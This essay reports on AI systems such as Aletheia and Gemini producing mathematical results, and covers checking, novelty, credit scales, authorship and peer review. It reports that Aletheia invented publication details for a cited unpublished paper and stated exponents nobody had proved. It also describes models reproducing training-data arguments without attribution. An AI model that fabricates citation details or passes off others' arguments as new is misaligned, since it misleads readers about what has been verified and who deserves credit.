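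The argument still works with the correct exponents, and the answer is still yes, but the result is weaker. Aletheia's exponents would make the multiple grow at least as fast as √k, while the correct ones guarantee only growth as fast as the fourth root of k. For k = 10,000, these are 100 and 10, ignoring constants. Someone who needed the growth rate for another proof could have relied on one that nobody had proved.

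Aletheia also cited the right paper for part of Problem 1105 but invented publication details for it. The paper was unpublished, and the false details might have led a reader to assume that referees had checked its proof.

Every source a proof depends on needs the kind of lookup Euiwoong Lee did for his Max-Cut proof. Researchers can delete references that play no part in the argument.

### Is the result new?

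The hardest part of the Erdős study was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended questions. At one stage, Feng and colleagues thought that nine of Aletheia's solutions were new. They had reduced this to five by the time they posted the study, and a reader's comment soon reduced it to four. The 13 meaningfully correct answers now fall into four categories:

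| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Found the first known answer to one part or version | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found a solution that people later located in earlier work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found an existing solution and cited it | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

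The label "open" is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved. On Bloom's site, it roughly means that at least one mathematician searched online for a solution and didn't find one. In late 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* listed published solutions to 10 Erdős problems that the site had not marked as solved.

Problem 397 is about the middle numbers in the even-numbered rows of Pascal's triangle (2, 6, 20, 70 and so on). Write C(m) for the middle number in row 2m. The question is whether products of different middle numbers are equal in only finitely many cases. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products, beginning with C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same family. The problem then turned out to be almost identical to one from a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team, and someone on a forum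 had called that problem "too easy". Liu writes that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems that AI solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit.

The answer to Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he posed the question. A supposed solution by GPT-5.2 Pro briefly attracted attention on social media. The Google team could correct the record quickly because Aletheia had already found the 1977 paper.

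### Rediscovery or memory?

A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without saying where it came from. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". For the rediscovered solutions, they searched Aletheia's reasoning logs to see whether it had opened the earlier source. The logs can show whether Aletheia looked something up, but not whether it had learned the argument in training.

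Problem 1089 is the most suspicious case. It concerns the maximum number of points in a high-dimensional space with only a few different distances between them. Eiichi Bannai and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opened that paper, but its logs contain many mentions of the sequel. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism.

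Wouter van Doorn noticed that Aletheia's construction for Problem 935 was the same as one he had posted on 20 November 2025 in a comment on a different Erdős problem. But according to the logs, Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the base model's training data, so Aletheia didn't copy him. Feng and colleagues add, however, that the argument is well known to experts and about as hard as an exercise for graduate students.

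Most researchers don't have complete logs or know exactly what a model was trained on, so they usually can't determine where an argument came from. They can still look for earlier versions and cite them. Searching for the mathematical statement itself works best, since a search for "Erdős" would have missed the Bannais' remark. In a fresh conversation, a model can suggest fields where the result might have appeared and other names for the same objects.

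### The perfect-matchings case

The techniques paper had a similar problem with the 1998 bound that Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi asked Gemini to improve. The bound, by Alexander Schrijver, applies to networks with two groups of n points, in which every point has k links to the other group. Schrijver proved that such a network has at least

((k − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / kᵏ⁻²)ⁿ

perfect matchings. For k = 3, this is (4/3)ⁿ.

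Gemini proved that the number of matchings is always higher than this bound. When k is at least 3, the bound is never a whole number, because k and k − 1 have no common factor. The number of matchings is a whole number, so it can't equal the bound.

For k = 3, Gemini also found a larger improvement by recovering a constant that Schrijver left out when he generalized a 1979 result by Marc Voorhoeve. This multiplies the bound by 81/32, or about 2.5. A network with ten points in each group must then have at least 45 perfect matchings, while Schrijver's formula guarantees only 18.

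Woodruff and colleagues now note that Gemini's result for k = 3 corresponds to an earlier bound by Leonid Gurvits. The proof was valid, so checking it more carefully would not have revealed that the result was already known.

Woodruff and colleagues' current version of Gemini's proof uses another inequality, which they credit to Gurvits. This suggests that it is useful to send a result to the people whose theorems it relies on before posting it. Feng and colleagues circulated their Erdős solutions privately among outside experts, which reduced the number of apparently new results before the study appeared. Van Doorn still found an earlier source that everyone had missed.

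### Corrections since February 2026

Feng and colleagues reclassified Problem 935 on 5 February, within days of posting the Erdős study. The correct count is therefore four new solutions and nine already known, but Jiang and colleagues still give the original count of five and eight in a survey published months later.

The Aletheia paper has been inconsistent too. In the 11 February version, Feng and colleagues reported four new solutions but listed five, including Problem 935. Their March revision corrects the list but still includes 935 among the new solutions it grades by significance. It also lowers Aletheia's main benchmark score. Anyone who cites these results should use the latest version and give its date.

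The count of four could fall again. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper limit on novelty, and think it highly plausible that people found the remaining solutions years ago but never considered them important enough to publish.

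## Recording and publishing the AI's contribution

Even after a result passes these checks, readers need to know how much of it came from AI. Feng and colleagues point out that even when a proof is certainly correct, outsiders can struggle to tell a major advance from a trivial one, so exaggerated claims spread easily on social media. They consulted a group of mathematicians, who wanted more transparency about both the AI's role and the importance of the results. Feng and colleagues then proposed two scales and a format for a short record.

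### Autonomy and significance

The idea comes from the levels that engineers use to classify self-driving cars. Those levels measure only autonomy. Feng and colleagues added a second scale for mathematical significance, because an AI can solve a trivial problem on its own or make a small contribution to an important result.

The autonomy scale has three letters:

- **H (primarily human):** People produce the core mathematics. AI at most does minor work, such as literature searches, basic calculations or routine proofs that the authors could have written themselves.
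- **C (collaboration):** People and AI both contribute something essential.
- **A (essentially autonomous):** AI produces the core mathematics. People may still ask the question, correct small inaccuracies and write the paper.

The significance scale runs from 0 to 4:

| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an Olympiad or as an exercise for PhD students |
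| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable peer-reviewed research journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Published in one of the five leading general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Important for a generation, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

The eigenweights paper is rated A2 because AI supplied all of its mathematics and the result is publishable. The paper on robust decision processes is rated H2 because Aletheia's better bound was a small part of it. Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 is rated A1 because the agent found it alone, but it doesn't amount to a research paper.

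The difference between H and C can be small. If a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the model contributes no mathematics of its own, Feng and colleagues classify the result as H, even if the research might never have happened without AI. Lee and Seo's paper on independent sets is C2 because Aletheia provided crucial ideas and key lemmas, but it might have been H2 if Aletheia's outline had been vaguer.

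Feng and colleagues made Level 2 wide to avoid arguments about ranking human research. It covers the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor to extremely influential, so readers learn little from a 2. The team warns the public not to take A2 or C2 as a sign that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians, and considers its own five Level 2 papers very uneven in difficulty and significance. Those papers were still awaiting journal decisions in February, so "publishable" was the team's own judgment.

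### The empty levels

In February 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to Level 3. That has changed. One of their examples of Level 4 is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was the only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems solved by the start of the year, as Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is another of the seven, so the proof Levent Alpöge announced in November is a Level 4 result on any reasonable reading. Whether it is A4 or C4 depends on how much Alpöge contributed.

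Ding also lists good candidates for Level 3: the disproof of a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an answer to whether solutions to Euler's equations for an ideal fluid can "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite in finite time.

Applied literally, the Level 3 criterion would exclude most new results for a while, because peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. It also works badly outside mathematics. For example, the linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees is a major advance in computer science, where researchers usually publish their best work at conferences.

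### Writing an interaction card

A human-AI interaction card is a short table that lists, in order, what each person and model contributed and links to the raw prompts and outputs. Feng and colleagues took the name from "model cards", which describe AI models.

One of their cards covers a paper that grew out of Problem 1051. Aletheia had proved that the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is irrational when the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grow quickly enough. Kevin Barreto and four other mathematicians then extended the result. Their card, in slightly plainer words, looks like this:

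| Step | Who | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Asked Problem 1051 as Erdős and Graham stated it in 1980 |
| 2 | Aletheia | Gave a correct solution |
| 3 | Human | Stated and proved a version with products of d neighboring terms, then asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Suggested raising each term in the product to its own power, with a heuristic argument but no proof |
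| 5 | Human | Weakened a condition, proved the new theorem rigorously and found examples showing that it is the best possible |

With d = 3, the sum in step 3 begins 1/(a₁a₂a₃) + 1/(a₂a₃a₄). Step 4 also allows sums such as 1/(a₁²a₂) + 1/(a₂²a₃) + …. Before step 5, the theorem required a certain quantity to tend to infinity, so that it eventually stayed above any given bound. The new version requires only that the quantity exceed every bound at some point, even if it drops again afterward. The sequence 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 8, … meets the new condition but not the old one.

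Feng and colleagues classify this paper as C2. They write in their introduction that their model "drove a generalization", but the card gives a more modest impression. It lists the individual steps, which readers can dispute much more easily than a verb like "drove". People took the first step beyond the original problem and proved the final theorem, while Deep Think suggested one extension without proving it.

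A card is easiest to write from notes made during the work. Each row should cover one contribution that changed the result. The AI's rows should show whether the output was correct, partial or only heuristic, and the human rows should include any hints. For example, a card for the Steiner tree proof would have to record that Karthik gave the public model an idea from Google's internal one. Feng and colleagues' cards leave out dates and failed attempts, but both are worth adding for readers who want to know how hard the result would be to repeat.

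Cards work best for a few orderly exchanges. Even the five rows above simplify a conversation that Feng and colleagues found "too messy to replicate exactly" when they tried to repeat it with Deep Think alone. A card for Matthew Schwartz's physics paper, which took more than 110 drafts, would be very long or leave out most of the work.

Feng and colleagues accept that the template won't suit every project. As a possible minimum for results at levels C and A, they suggest publishing the most important raw prompts and outputs, including those that contain the AI's essential new insights. They propose no minimum for level H, so authors, who choose their own level, can avoid publishing any prompts or outputs by choosing H.

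### Who should sign the paper

Tony Feng is the sole author of the eigenweights paper, although AI produced all its mathematics. Feng and colleagues believe that only people should be authors, even when an AI's contribution would traditionally have earned co-authorship. Their main reason is that an author is accountable for everything in the paper, and only people can bear that responsibility. This responsibility includes properly crediting earlier work, which formal verification can't guarantee. For example, Lean could have confirmed Aletheia's answer to Problem 1089 without revealing that the Bannais had published one in 1981.

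This is a good argument about responsibility, but authors traditionally also receive credit for the discovery. When AI has done all the mathematics, listing only human authors correctly shows who is responsible for the paper but misleads readers about who made the discovery. Such a paper therefore needs a card or some other prominent disclosure.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) takes the same position on authorship. A working group published it on 2 June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it had 4,445 signatories by late November. The group asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used, to look actively for the sources behind an AI's ideas, and to state in the paper when they cannot trace them. Jarod Alper and Johannes Schmitt, two of the mathematicians Feng and colleagues had consulted, belonged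 to the group, but the group did not recommend the cards or the levels.

Most publishers also do not accept AI tools as authors, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which reasons that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper.

OpenAI, by contrast, listed itself as the sole author of its paper on the unit distance problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said it would be wrong to single out the people who wrote the prompts and checked the proof, because the whole company had made the result possible.

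A company can at least correct a paper, though a reader with a question may not know whom to ask. Listing the AI system as the author would show more accurately where a proof came from, but somebody else would have to answer for it. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions several mathematicians who did not sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI that generates a valid proof should sometimes be an author. The post defends human authorship as a political choice rather than a logical consequence of the concept of an author.

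In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving people no credit for work that standard AI tools could have done, even if a person did it by hand. Choosing the problem, making a decisive observation and taking responsibility would still count. Authors would disclose what AI did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, normally without advertising the product, which would reduce the publicity value of mentioning AI. The credit rule would be hard to apply consistently, because a proof that earned its author credit in January might earn none in December if a stronger model had come out.

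### Disclosure in practice

Many journals, publishers and professional organizations already have guidelines on disclosing the use of AI and other tools, according to the Leiden Declaration. The guidelines don't show how many authors follow them, or how many use AI without mentioning it. Disclosures also vary in form. Feng and colleagues cite three AI-assisted papers that each documented the AI's contributions differently, and the recent papers on spanning trees describe the AI's role in prose.

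Neither the cards nor the levels seem to have caught on outside Google, and researchers have continued to propose their own scales. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), Level 4 is an agent that works for hours or days on a researcher's plan, with occasional human review. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Level 4 is a system that comes up with its own subsidiary questions within a broad field chosen by people. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has another scale, from L0 to L4. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a 4 has nothing to do with autonomy. Until one scale becomes standard, a sentence describing who did what is more informative than a number.

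Feng and colleagues expected something like this. They called their scales a starting point and wrote that any universal standard would have to come from mathematicians themselves. Their practice of reporting autonomy and significance separately may outlast the labels, since *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also recommends it.

### More papers than referees can read

Woodruff and colleagues warn of an "impending crisis in peer review". If researchers can produce a dense technical paper in a fraction of the usual time, as Fortnow did with eight prompts, checking papers will become the slowest part of research. Human referees were already under strain. Woodruff and colleagues propose using AI to review papers as well, and cite the flaw Gemini found in the cryptography preprint as evidence that it can.

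Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, already sees more bad papers. He told 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that more people without mathematical training are writing papers about small counterexamples they found with language models. He says they often don't understand the content and the papers are often very unpleasant to read. This is one person's impression, but it fits the prediction.

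AI review should help with papers that are wrong, but it will help less with those that are correct and unimportant. If submissions to a journal tripled and its referees had no more time than before, an AI screen would have to turn away two-thirds of the papers for the referees to keep up. It couldn't do that by finding errors if most of the papers were correct. Someone has to decide which results matter, and Feng and colleagues insist that only experts in the field can do this.

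False alarms are another problem. The STOC authors could ignore a mistaken objection, but an author may not be able to if an AI screen has rejected the paper.

The Leiden group would shift more of the work to authors by asking them for precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. It also suggests that mathematical organizations could require a human description of the central arguments or an outside review before submission. These requirements would slow down people who submit papers they don't understand, but also make more work for careful authors.

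Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want to change the incentive to publish so much. They write that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help, so a list of papers is no longer decisive evidence of ability. They would rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring when hiring and training mathematicians. This addresses the cause of the surge in papers more directly than better screening, but universities change their hiring criteria slowly and referees need help now.

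### The Fields medalists' statement

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a statement against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field a week before the statement. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and more than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

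The medalists argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now supply the answer without the rest of this process. The medalists also say that companies often rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work. But they think AI could speed up genuine mathematical study, depending on how people use it.

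Oum welcomed the statement but also worries about projects that run a model on many problems and announce the few it solves. Aletheia's Erdős run was one such project, although Feng and colleagues also published its failure rate and described most of the new solutions as elementary.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two very different replies. In one, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and regularly use theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. But people wrote and understood its individual parts,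 which may not be true of 17 million lines of Lean code.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts the distinction between results and understanding but thinks the medalists missed the main problem. Universities and journals have rewarded producing papers for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. He thinks the medalists should have used their influence to change what the profession rewards. This is the more damaging criticism because mathematicians can act on it without any AI company's cooperation.

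András Juhász of Oxford wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but he does not want to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working (*AI and Mathematics*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, did not sign. He begins *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He started with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between powers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those numbers differ by 2. The story suggests that a problem can still teach people something after someone else has solved it, although it may have helped that Gowers didn't know about Euler's proof.

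If proofs are no longer a good proxy for understanding, mathematicians need something else to reward. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned. A researcher with a correct but baffling AI proof could start such an explanation by describing how a person might have thought of the proof's main idea.
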